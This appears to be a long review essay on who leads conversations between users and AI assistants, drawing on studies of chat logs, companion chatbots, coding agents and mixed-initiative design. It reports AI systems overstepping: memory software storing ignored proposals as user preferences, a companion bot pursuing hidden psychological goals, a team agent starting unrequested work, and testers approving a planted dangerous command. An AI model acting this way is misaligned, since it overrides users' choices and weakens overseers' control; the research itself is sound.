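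That conclusion needs some qualification, because a personal subject evidently isn't enough to make people follow suggestions. The assistant role covered impersonal work such as drafting emails and translating. But the adviser role's most common subjects were health and money, which are personal, and users still passed over its suggestions in 55.6 percent of conversations.

Role-play may explain part of the difference, since it made up 43.3 percent of companion conversations. When the model describes a locked door and asks what the hero does next, the user has to answer to keep the game going. Each answer counts as following, even though the user may well have chosen the game, the setting and the hero.

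The link between steering and the disclosure of personal information has a similar problem. Users disclosed personal data in roughly 60 percent of conversations where they followed a suggestion and 40 percent of those where they turned the suggestions down. Some of this difference comes from the definition, because supplying requested information is one of the two ways to follow a suggestion.

### Proposals that nobody accepted

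Users often ask about something else instead of accepting or refusing an offer. The count above includes such an offer as a failure, but an assistant that keeps notes between sessions may still carry it into a later session.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested this with invented users and scripted conversations. In one script, the assistant announces that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward," or asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user for birthday drinks. The assistant should accept the invitation if the user agreed to the default, and otherwise ask first.

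The researchers replayed histories of 18 sessions to two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each tested with two language models, and then inspected what the assistants had stored. The four combinations kept between 22 and 65 percent of the proposals that the user had ignored, and recorded 86 to 100 percent of those they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

In one case from a related test, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors over versions read by celebrities, and the user responded by asking when her passport expired. The memory software saved a note that she preferred author-read audiobooks. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested bought an author-read one without checking, and one attributed the choice to "your preference."

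The note would have been right only if silence meant consent, as Walker and Whittaker assumed for conversations between people. The assistant's idea had become part of the agenda without explicit acceptance. The scripts were written to provoke such errors, so they don't show how often this happens to real users. But they do show that an agenda can shift in a way that counting followed suggestions would miss.

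### A companion with a hidden plan

An assistant can also take the dialogue initiative by asking questions, even when there is no task to finish. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied this with Day, a chatbot they built as a companion, not a work tool. Over about a month, 22 adults, most in their twenties, held about 192 sessions with it. They were paid to complete at least eight short sessions and an interview, and on average they chatted for far longer than the required 40 minutes.

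Before each session with Day, one language model read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a plan containing a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to the participant, a list of memories and a set of goals. A second model then held the conversation with this plan in its instructions. For one participant, the goals included exploring the roots of their feelings of guilt. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but did not know about the plans.

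The instructions also gave Day one of two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day kept to a subject, asked probing questions and persisted when the participant tried to deflect them. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it followed the participant's cues but also changed the subject at random and claimed to be bored. The strategy depended on the date, so 18 of the 22 participants encountered both.

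Half the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of the way it asked questions. One said she was "just responding to Day, who had more control." Another felt she had no time to organize her thoughts because the questions never stopped, and Day brought up law school again after she had tried to move on. A participant who used the horizontal version was annoyed that it changed the subject every five answers.

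Yun and colleagues printed an exchange that shows both habits in a few lines. Day asked a participant whether she found it hard to accept praise. She said she wasn't sure. Day then said it was bored with heavy subjects and asked what had surprised her about living in South Dakota. She wrote that she had things to do and ended the chat.

Other participants stayed and took back the lead with their own questions or commands. One asked Day questions until it stopped acting as the interviewer. Another ignored Day's questions and asked her own, "so that he would work for me, not me for him." A third switched to direct commands when he wanted more control.

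Four participants, however, appreciated Day's initiative. One said that Day changed her train of thought by not dwelling on her complaints, whereas ChatGPT agreed with her and let her spiral. Twelve of the 22 participants acted on Day's suggestions. One went to a bookstore with his girlfriend, and others paused mid-chat to meditate.

In the final interview, Yun and colleagues revealed the profiles, memories, goals and strategies. All 22 participants saw their conversations differently afterward, but their feelings varied widely. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation." Another liked the design but would have preferred not to know about it, because he would now look for hooks in every message. A third was indifferent and said people don't need to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one.

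The reveal also corrected some specific beliefs. One participant had thought that Day learned from her reactions to stop probing, but the horizontal version never probed. Half the group became more critical of such moments. Before the reveal, they had a reasonable but wrong explanation of why the conversation went as it did, and some had adjusted their behavior hoping to influence a strategy that was fixed. But 16 of the 22 still credited Day with adapting to them.

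The study is good evidence that people can notice an assistant leading them and still misread the reason, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary assistants lead. Yun and colleagues instructed Day to be persistent or restless, did not compare it with a version that had no strategy, and relied on interviews with participants instead of counting who led each turn. A companion's user also has no report to finish. Someone with a deadline might resist abrupt changes of subject sooner, but might think less before accepting a sensible offer to write the next section.

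### Settled habits and the user's share of the lead

A user who wants to keep the lead can ask for it, for instance by telling the assistant to list ideas without drafting anything, but most people may never try. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the first message of each session and separated the user's request from the wording around it. In "Can you help me write a story?", the request is for a story, and "can you help me" is the wording around it.

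They converted each part into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart these were. A request or a form of wording counted as a new type if it was far enough from everything the same user had written before. Among the 2,032 most active users, the average number of types after *i* sessions closely followed two curves:

types of request ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

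After 20 sessions, there were about 14 types of request but only 3.5 types of wording. Most of the variety in wording appeared within the first five sessions.

Users also tended to keep the phrases they tried early. Those who wrote "can you" in their first five sessions used it in 23 percent of later ones, compared with 2 percent for everyone else. This doesn't prove that the early sessions formed the habit, because some people would say "can you" to anyone. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations with a statistical model that allows for differences between users. But early use of a phrase is itself a fixed fact about each user, so the model cannot fully distinguish it from a lifelong way of speaking, and they make no causal claim.

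Users' wording habits could also weaken. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again, about as varied as it had been at the start.

People explored fewer ways of asking, but the range of things they asked for kept growing at a steady rate. This is evidence against the idea that assistants had narrowed people's agendas from one session to the next. The logs cannot show what happened later in each session, where closing offers appear. A narrow set of opening phrases might still make it harder for users to discover instructions that let them keep leading the conversation, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

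Within conversations, too, users supply much of the direction. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* also sorted user messages from real multi-turn chats: 36.4 percent were new requests, 30.5 percent were follow-ups with concrete feedback, and 33.1 percent were follow-ups without feedback. The last group would presumably include a bare "yes" to an offer, but also questions like "And does George like it too?", where the user keeps the lead. Brief acceptances therefore probably made up well under a third of the user messages in that collection.

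*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample to the assistant taking over, even though the task invited it to lead. The researchers asked 107 people with little or no experience of ChatGPT to make it act as their personal teacher on the dangers of social media. Each person had three conversations before a short training in writing prompts and three after it, for a total of 642 conversations.

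The learners led most exchanges, a role a teacher would normally take. They followed ChatGPT's answers with a question or command more than 70 percent of the time. When ChatGPT asked for their opinion, they gave it directly only 19 percent of the time and replied with another question 65 percent of the time. Under the 1990 rules, a question asked in reply to another question does not take control, so these counts somewhat overstate the learners' lead. They still show that the learners often declined to follow ChatGPT's line of questioning.

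Another weakness is the labels, which GPT-4o assigned with an average accuracy of 73 percent. It was least accurate on the types of utterance these results depend on. Human annotators agreed no better than chance about which utterances were yes-or-no questions, the form many closing offers take. A command can also be an acceptance, as in "Yes, explain that one."

The learner study doesn't really conflict with the rise that Karnam and colleagues found. Koyuturk and colleagues collected their data between October 2023 and February 2024, before GPT-4o was released, when users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in only about 11 percent of the donated conversations. Over the whole period of the donated histories, users followed ChatGPT in fewer than one turn in five.

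Some of the learners also deliberately let ChatGPT lead. One version of the training taught learners to tell ChatGPT to ask the questions, and they did this much more often afterward. In a log of such a session, the assistant appears to take the dialogue initiative repeatedly, but it is following an instruction from the user's first message.

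## How agents come to choose the work

In a chat, the user types something before each step, even if it is only "yes." A user who gives an agent a goal may type nothing more for half an hour while the agent takes dozens of steps without proposing them first. Delegation can therefore shift the task initiative to the agent faster than a series of accepted offers, although people who delegate also have ways to keep it.

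### From a goal to a finished report

Suppose the bus-report user had worked with an agent instead. She gives it a folder of passenger figures, names her three topics and asks for a finished report. The agent has to divide this goal into subtasks, such as cleaning the figures, comparing them with earlier years and drafting chapters, and order them. It begins with the daytime routes, where the figures are complete. Then it finds that the night-bus file has no winter data, so it writes only one paragraph on night buses and adds a chapter on fares. When it finishes, it sends her a summary and asks whether she would like more on fares or a comparison with two neighboring towns.

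She set the goal, like the mechanic's customer in Maes's comparison, but the agent decided most of what the goal meant. Both options in the agent's closing question also leave the night buses unchanged.

| Step | What the agent settles | How the user can still redirect the work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | Whatever the request leaves open | Write a more exact request |
| Dividing the work | Which subtasks the goal requires | Change the plan, if the agent shows one before it starts |
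| Ordering the subtasks | What comes first and what gets the leftover time | Change the plan, or interrupt |
| Acting | Which files, sources and methods to use | Refuse an action, if the agent asks for permission, or interrupt |
| Reporting | Which results and options the user sees | Ask for something that is not among the options |

Redirecting an agent is easiest before it starts, when one sentence is enough to move the night buses to the front. It is harder at the end, because the user has to notice what is missing and have finished work redone. Permission requests in between help less than one might expect from how many there are, because each covers a single action, such as opening a file, and none would show the user that the night buses had been cut to a paragraph.

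Chu-Carroll and Brown identify task initiative by looking for proposals, but an agent with permission to act can do so without proposing anything first. An annotator who read only the messages would credit the user with most of the task initiative, because the user wrote the only request.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) avoids this problem by counting decisions instead of messages. Anthropic develops the Claude language models and sells Claude Code, an agent used mostly for programming. The company used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and to attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done. They made only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files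 to change and which commands to run.

By this count, programmers who use an agent usually keep the task initiative. The count probably overstates somewhat how often they do, because the model could list only the decisions it recognized, and it may have missed choices such as giving the night buses one paragraph. Planning and execution also overlap in practice. An agent that fills a gap in the data with a chapter on fares solves an execution problem, but it also changes what the report is about.

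In the same sessions, Claude took about 10 actions on average for each message from the user, and a typical session had about four turns. Claude took about 16 actions per message where it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made most of the execution decisions. But it also did more for users whom the model rated as experts at the task, with about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per message, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. An expert who says exactly what she wants can let an agent work longer between messages and still direct the work.

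*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions by Tang and colleagues, which found that developers rarely specified a task at the outset and refined their requests along the way. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues gave 16 people a side panel that listed the decisions an agent was making as it built them a web application or a video. The participants noticed choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

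When users step in, they tend to correct the work and keep the goal. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user corrected the agent's output meticulously while keeping a stable goal. These users accounted for 36.7 percent even of "vibe coding" sessions, in which people leave the coding to the agent, while users who changed their goal midway accounted for 4.6 percent.

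Delegation of this kind is growing fast, but it is far less common than chatting. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that weekly use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, rose sharply over the first half of 2026, though far fewer people used it than ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64 percent of the text that the two products generated for OpenAI's business customers in June 2026. Agents generate far more text per request than chatbots do, so this share is a poor measure of how many people delegate.

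### How much people let Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. At the time, the program asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without confirmation, in roughly 20 percent of their sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

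Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the interruption rate supports it less than it seems to. The rate is measured per turn, and a turn with more actions gives the user more chances to interrupt. In the June figures, novices' turns had five actions and experts' turns had 12. If the same were true of new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This comparison is rough, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool, but it shows that people could interrupt more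 often per turn while interrupting less often per action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic points out.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early fall 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed as well as the models' abilities. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users had doubled by mid-February, bringing in a more varied group, and because people returning from the holidays had switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

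Turn length measures autonomy but can't show who chose the work. The reasons turns ended are more informative. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. Another 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 percent were to get approval for an action.

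Anthropic describes these stops as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but Claude also takes the task initiative in some of them. For example, when it asks whether to use approach A or B, it has already decided which approaches are worth considering. The user supplies the content when Claude asks what a vague request means.

Users interrupted Claude mostly to fix problems with the work. In 32 percent of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in only 5 percent they changed the requirements. Claude sorted the cases, and the list leaves out less common reasons, but few interruptions seem to have changed the agenda.

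### Losing the lead or supervising

The February figures could mean that experienced users are losing the initiative to an agent they no longer check or, as Anthropic believes, that they are moving from approving each step to supervising.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) draws on observations of and interviews with 19 developers to adapt Sheridan's framework of supervisory control, which was developed for people who oversee automated machinery. In Sheridan's account, a supervisor plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. A person who only monitors and intervenes is therefore doing just part of the job, and is leaving out the planning, which matters most for initiative.

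Programmers do appear to plan. They made most of the planning decisions in the June study, and they closely examine the plans Claude shows them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans presented for approval, but only 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action. Some gap is to be expected, since most single actions are routine and should be approved, but people evidently also treat plans as open to challenge. But Claude doesn't show a plan in every session, and the people who ask for one are probably those who most want to direct the work.

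Monitoring is much weaker. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to justify a product change. But neither fact easily explains the decline over the session, which suggests that approval becomes a habit.

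Anthropic has since stopped relying on these approvals for most users. On August 14, 2026, it made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. The check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment, so it would presumably allow an unrequested chapter on fares. Users probably lose little initiative through this change, because people who approved 97 percent of requests were hardly using approvals to steer. But they now have to direct the work in other ways, by writing the goal, changing the plan or interrupting.

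Watching an agent is also hard. Before building their side panel, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a technology company, most of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the running record of the agent's steps unreadable. One who couldn't judge what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it." Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) didn't follow the whole record either. They looked up answers to particular questions, and some cared mainly about the final result.

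People who run several agents have even less attention for each one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even nontechnical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many turned to what the researchers call "meta-work," such as building tools to keep track of the agents. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects this with an old idea from safety research, that automation changes people's work instead of reducing it. It also notes that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working. An employee who answers whichever agent is waiting lets the agents set the order of her day, even if she wrote all their goals.

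The supervision account fits programmers fairly well, mainly because they still do most of the planning. There is less reason to expect it to fit other kinds of work. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A test may catch a missing feature in a program, but there is no such test for a report that has only one paragraph on the night buses.

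### An agent that starts work in a team

Claude Code normally waits for someone to give it a task. By late 2026, companies were also selling personal agents that start tasks without being asked, such as OpenAI's Dots. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) discusses Dots among the "always-on" agents that leave people to review consequential work. The best account of using such an agent day to day comes from inside Google.

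*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, a proactive assistant that more than 20 teams at the company used over five months. Like a colleague, it had its own account and joined team chats, documents, code and bug trackers. Members could call on it, but it also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and created documents when the conversation suggested they were needed. It wrote more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, most of them software engineers.

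Teams had several ways to restrict the agent. Every member had to consent before it joined, and a team administrator chose the folders, documents and parts of the bug tracker it could open by default. Members could adjust its access to their own files. The agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list. Anyone could tag a message, document or bug #NoAgent to keep the agent from reading it. Teams could also remove the agent from a chat or give it their own written instructions.

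Apart from the written instructions, these settings mostly controlled what the agent could see and whom it could contact. They did less to limit which work it could start, which caused much of the trouble. The agent treated every file as current, so it took differences between versions of a document for errors. It once left many comments overnight, and a group of developers spent part of the next morning going through them. It turned informal brainstorming into documents that, one participant said, nobody ever opened. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

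In the terms used for two-person dialogue, the agents took the dialogue initiative with the comments and the task initiative with the documents. In both cases, an agent's idea of what needed doing created work for other people. A team has to consider a comment that might be right, whereas a chat user can ignore a follow-up offer without consequence.

Meeting proposals also placed a social burden on people. During a lively discussion, the agent pointed out that two people were talking about different things and asked whether they would like to meet. One participant recalled thinking they were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat." Another observed that the proposal obliged someone to turn down a meeting with a colleague, even though neither of them had wanted to meet.

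The agent could reduce how much other people did. One participant noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and said nothing. The participant said, "Really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all."

The same forwardness was useful at other times. One engineer had posted a design document in the chat, where it got lost for a month. When a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, it found this one, and the lead approved it. The agent also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. People praised it for suggesting that a long exchange become a meeting, though the same kind of suggestion annoyed people elsewhere. These suggestions were welcome when a discussion had stalled, but the agent could not reliably judge whether one had.

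Reactions to the agent varied accordingly. One participant called it a "lifesaver," while another felt that management had "thrust" it upon the team and compared it to the person who talks most and is least invited. Some disliked software telling them what to do, while others wanted more direction. One hoped the agent would challenge people as a good program manager does, and another was glad when it warned that their work had drifted from the team's plan. People were more patient with its mistakes when they felt they had chosen to try it, but formal consent did not guarantee this feeling. One participant complained that nobody on the team had agreed to private messages, although the approved list existed to prevent unwanted ones.

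Several participants thought the agent should earn its freedom to act. One compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams created a similar trial period by giving the agent low-stakes tasks in the team's chat, where they could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers build in a trial period, so that a team releases proactive abilities gradually.

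The proposal is sensible, but the interviews also show why it may be hard to carry out. The agent did some things very well and others very badly, so a team could infer little from its success at debugging about whether it would interrupt at a bad moment. People also couldn't be sure that a correction had lasted. One participant had told the agent to respond less and had no idea where, if anywhere, it had stored the instruction. A team might have to grant each kind of initiative separately, after the agent has shown it can handle that kind.

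The study can't show how common these reactions were, because the researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, all at one technology company. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, though they had no access to the raw interviews. The study didn't compare teams with and without the agent. Four of the 17 participants had used it for only a week, so the interviews also provide little evidence of how a team's view changes over time.

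### Five weeks with the same teammate

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed such changes from session to session in 17 undergraduate teams on one course. The teams solved problems with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in a weekly chat of about ten minutes. The agent spoke in response to triggers, such as the group agreeing too quickly or a member going silent, and the system limited it to roughly 30 percent of the turns.

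The researchers randomly gave nine teams a "Cognitive" version, which asked what-if questions and raised perspectives the group had overlooked. The other eight got a "Supportive" version, which invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged neglected contributions. The Cognitive version could not supply final answers, and the Supportive version could not propose solutions. Both therefore took the dialogue initiative repeatedly but left most of the task initiative with the students. The analysis covers 48 students in four of the five weekly sessions, because a technical fault spoiled the other session.

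From the first session, students used more social language when replying to the Supportive agent than to the Cognitive one, and the gap did not grow. The evidence for the gap is weak (p = 0.095).

Students' ratings of helpfulness changed from session to session, rising when the agent contributed more and falling when it contributed less. The Supportive agent was rated lower throughout, and some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man." Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings, and there was no sign that earlier impressions carried over into later ratings. This counts somewhat against the idea that an agent builds up trust over time, although finding an agent helpful in a ten-minute exercise takes much less commitment than letting it edit a team's documents.

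Students' view of their own teamwork changed more slowly. After each session they rated whether members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive agent began below teams with the Cognitive agent and ended above them. When the researchers shuffled the two labels among the teams 10,000 times, a pattern this strong appeared in only about 1.5 percent of the shuffles. Students' use of positive words in their spoken reflections changed in a similar way. A study that stopped after the first session would have favored the Cognitive agent on both measures.

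The teams may have improved because weeks of invitations from the agent taught them to include everyone. They may instead have grown closer by coping with a teammate they found useless, since the teams that found the agent least helpful improved the most (a correlation of 0.64). Nixon and colleagues could not separate these explanations with only 17 teams. They also had no teams without an agent and did not measure who led the discussions, so the students may also have improved by relying less on the agent's lead.

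## When an assistant should act, ask or wait

An assistant that acts without being asked, as Team Agent did, has to guess whether people want its help and will sometimes guess wrong. In 1999, Horvitz worked out how sure an assistant should be before it acts on such a guess. His rule weighs the benefit of helping a user who wants help against the harm of bothering one who doesn't.

### From four outcomes to a threshold

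Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to open the user's calendar. The user either wants this or doesn't, and the assistant either does it or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
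| Assistant acts | 1 | 0.4 |
| Assistant waits | 0.7 | 1 |

If the assistant misses a chance to help here, the user loses fairly little because she can still open the calendar herself. An unwanted action is worse, because she has to notice and undo it.

The assistant has only an estimate, *p*, of the probability that she wants the action, given evidence such as the text of her email. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

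acting = 1 × *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.6*p*

waiting = 0.7 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.3*p*

As *p* rises, acting becomes more attractive and waiting becomes less attractive. The two are equally attractive at a threshold that Horvitz calls *p*\*, which here is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The assistant should act when *p* is above this threshold and wait when it is below.

The same calculation works for any four utilities. Let the harm be what the user loses when the assistant takes an unwanted action instead of waiting (1 − 0.4 = 0.6), and the benefit what she gains when it takes a wanted one (1 − 0.7 = 0.3). Then

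*p*\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Because the harm is twice the benefit in this example, the assistant should act only if the user is at least twice as likely to want the action as not.

Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting should change with the situation. If the user is focused on another task, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold rises. A larger screen lowers it because a needless calendar window is less likely to cover her work. It also falls when she is in a hurry, since missing a chance to help then does her more harm.

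### Asking before acting

An assistant can also ask. A needless question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but a question before a wanted action is slightly worse than simply doing it. If asking has a utility of 0.9 when she wants the action and 0.85 when she doesn't, then

asking = 0.9 × *p* + 0.85 × (1 − *p*) = 0.85 + 0.05*p*

This gives two thresholds instead of one. The assistant should wait when *p* is below 0.15/0.35 (about 0.43), ask when it is between that and 0.45/0.55 (about 0.82), and act when it is higher.

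When the assistant can ask, it takes fewer actions on its own but approaches the user more often. At probabilities between 0.43 and 0.67, it now asks where it would otherwise have waited. Asking whether to do something already takes the task initiative, even though the user can refuse, so she keeps the initiative only when the assistant waits.

### How LookOut applied the rule

LookOut, the scheduling program that showed that initiative and authority can be separate, used these two thresholds. It estimated the probability with a text classifier, which Horvitz's group first trained on about 1,000 email messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The program kept learning from its user by storing a message as another relevant example if she opened the calendar soon after reading it. Users could set the thresholds directly or set the utilities from which LookOut calculated them.

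A good guess could still come too early. The group measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. This time rose with the length of the message and then leveled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers, and it could also learn an individual user's timing from that user's behavior.

The rule is one of twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces. Several concern what happens when the program guesses wrong, and these do the most to keep the user in control.

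| Principle | What LookOut did |
|---|---|
| Let users start and stop the service directly | Kept an icon on the screen at all times, and left when the user said "no" or "not now" |
| Make poor guesses cheap | Treated silence as a refusal, and disappeared after a short apologetic gesture |
| Do less when uncertain, but do it correctly | Showed the whole week if it could not identify the day |
| Let users refine the result | Filled in an appointment for the user to edit |

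LookOut waited longer for an answer when it estimated that the user was likely to want the service, or when she said "hmmm." In manual mode, its icon could show a red check mark whenever LookOut would otherwise have acted, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. That let her judge LookOut's guesses before allowing it to interrupt her.

LookOut treats a user's silence as a refusal, whereas the memory software in the grass-stain test often stored an assistant's proposal as a fact after the user had ignored it. LookOut's design is safer for the agenda because a user's plans stay the same if she says nothing.

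Horvitz's paper describes a design and gives timing data from several users, but it doesn't compare people who worked with LookOut to people who worked without it. The principles also fit a program with one narrow service better than they fit a chat assistant. LookOut could offer only appointments, so even accepting many offers in a row could not have turned the user's work into a different project.

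### Forty offers that are easy to ignore

A follow-up offer at the end of a chat reply does little harm if the user doesn't want it, because she can skip the sentence. Suppose the utility of an unwanted action is therefore 0.9 instead of 0.4, while the other three outcomes in the first table keep their values. The harm falls to 0.1, the benefit is still 0.3, and without the option of asking, *p*\* drops to 0.25. (Adding that option at its earlier values changes nothing, because making the offer now beats asking at every probability.)

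Suppose the probability that she wants what the assistant suggests is 0.3 in each of 40 turns. The rule allows an offer every time, because an offer has an expected utility of 0.93 and waiting has 0.91. She can be expected to want only 12 of the 40 offers, but each one still gains her 0.02 on average.

The four utilities describe a single turn, so they leave out the person's gradual loss of control over the agenda, which no single offer causes. If the rule is applied turn by turn, both accepted offers in the bus-report session count as successes.

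The rule can include this loss if someone puts a price on it. Suppose each offer costs the user an extra amount *c*, whether she wants it or not, because it makes her a little less likely to pursue her own plan. The harm becomes 0.1 + *c* and the benefit 0.3 − *c*, so

*p*\* = (0.1 + *c*) / 0.4

A penalty of 0.02 per offer raises the threshold to 0.3 and cancels the advantage of making the offers. The penalty could also grow during a session. If it is 0.001 for every offer the assistant has already made, the first 20 offers are worth making and later ones are not. These penalties are invented, like the utilities, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But the example shows that a penalty too small to notice in any one turn can reverse what the assistant should do over a long session.

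The rule also assumes the user already has a goal for the assistant to detect. LookOut's user either wanted to make an appointment or didn't. The bus-report user had no view about a chapter on fares until the assistant suggested one, and she may have formed the goal only when she answered "yes". An assistant that learns *p* from such answers will become more confident that she wants what it proposes.

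### What an interruption costs

Researchers have studied one of the rule's costs, breaking someone's concentration, for decades. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible described a system that asked computer users from time to time how interruptible they felt. It learned to predict this from their activity and weighed each incoming notification against the expected cost of showing it. In *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces*, Hui, Gustafson and colleagues complained that most assistants built on decision theory still left out many of the costs that matter to their users.

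How much a message disrupts someone also depends on when it arrives during a task, so delaying it is often better than dropping it. *When2Talk* (2026) applies this to an assistant for car passengers, which can speak immediately, later or not at all. *Jarvis* (2026), about an assistant that joins spoken group conversations, notes that earlier research dealt with single notifications. A spoken remark also takes up time when someone else might have talked.

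A follow-up offer interrupts almost nothing, because it arrives when the assistant has finished its answer and the user has to decide what to do next anyway. But she is also most open to suggestions then, so better timing could make an assistant less annoying while giving it more influence over her agenda.

Language models seem to need some restraint. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models acted as teachers for code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. They stepped in earlier and more often than human teachers, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave hints.

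Some of this restraint can come from a separate check before the assistant speaks. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tested assistants on first-person video paired with a year of personal memories.

 

An assistant scored only if it said the right thing at the right time and kept quiet otherwise. Models that did this less than 10 percent of the time reached about 38 percent when the system organized the memories better and checked whether each one justified an interruption, not just whether it was relevant.

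It is also unclear who should judge whether the timing was right. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), most earlier tests of timing assumed one correct moment, often in artificial conversations. Its own test for group chats uses the participants' judgments of when they would have wanted the AI's contribution.

### A current version of the threshold

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a threshold very close to Horvitz's but split his probability in two. One estimate, *p*ₙ, is the probability that the user needs help. The other is the probability that she would accept an offer. The assistant makes the offer only if the probability of acceptance is at least

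harm / (harm + *p*ₙ × benefit)

When the assistant is certain that she needs help, *p*ₙ is 1 and the formula is the same as Horvitz's. With a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.3, the threshold is then 0.25. It rises to 0.4 if the need is 50 percent likely, and to 0.77 if it is 10 percent likely. When an estimate falls close to the threshold, the model reasons longer before deciding.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity. More than half of the offers made by GPT-4o, which had no such threshold, were false alarms. Their own small model, trained for the purpose, had a false-alarm rate of 23 percent and missed very few chances to help. Part of this improvement came from starting with a newer model. Before the training, it already had a false-alarm rate of 27 percent, but it missed about a quarter of the chances to help.

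The experiments also show why a system should assess need and acceptance separately. When the system considered only acceptance and assumed the need, fewer than half of its offers were right, compared with 77 percent when it considered both. Fu and colleagues explain that users often accept useful suggestions that come at a bad time. The "users" were mostly three language models voting on what a person would want, although they agreed with human volunteers on 89 percent of a sample.

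A formula of this kind needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that users want help in about 30 percent of the cases where the model estimates a 30 percent chance that they do. With an untrained model's uncalibrated estimates, a threshold calculated with the formula caught only 39 percent of the chances to help, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92 percent and raised fewer false alarms.

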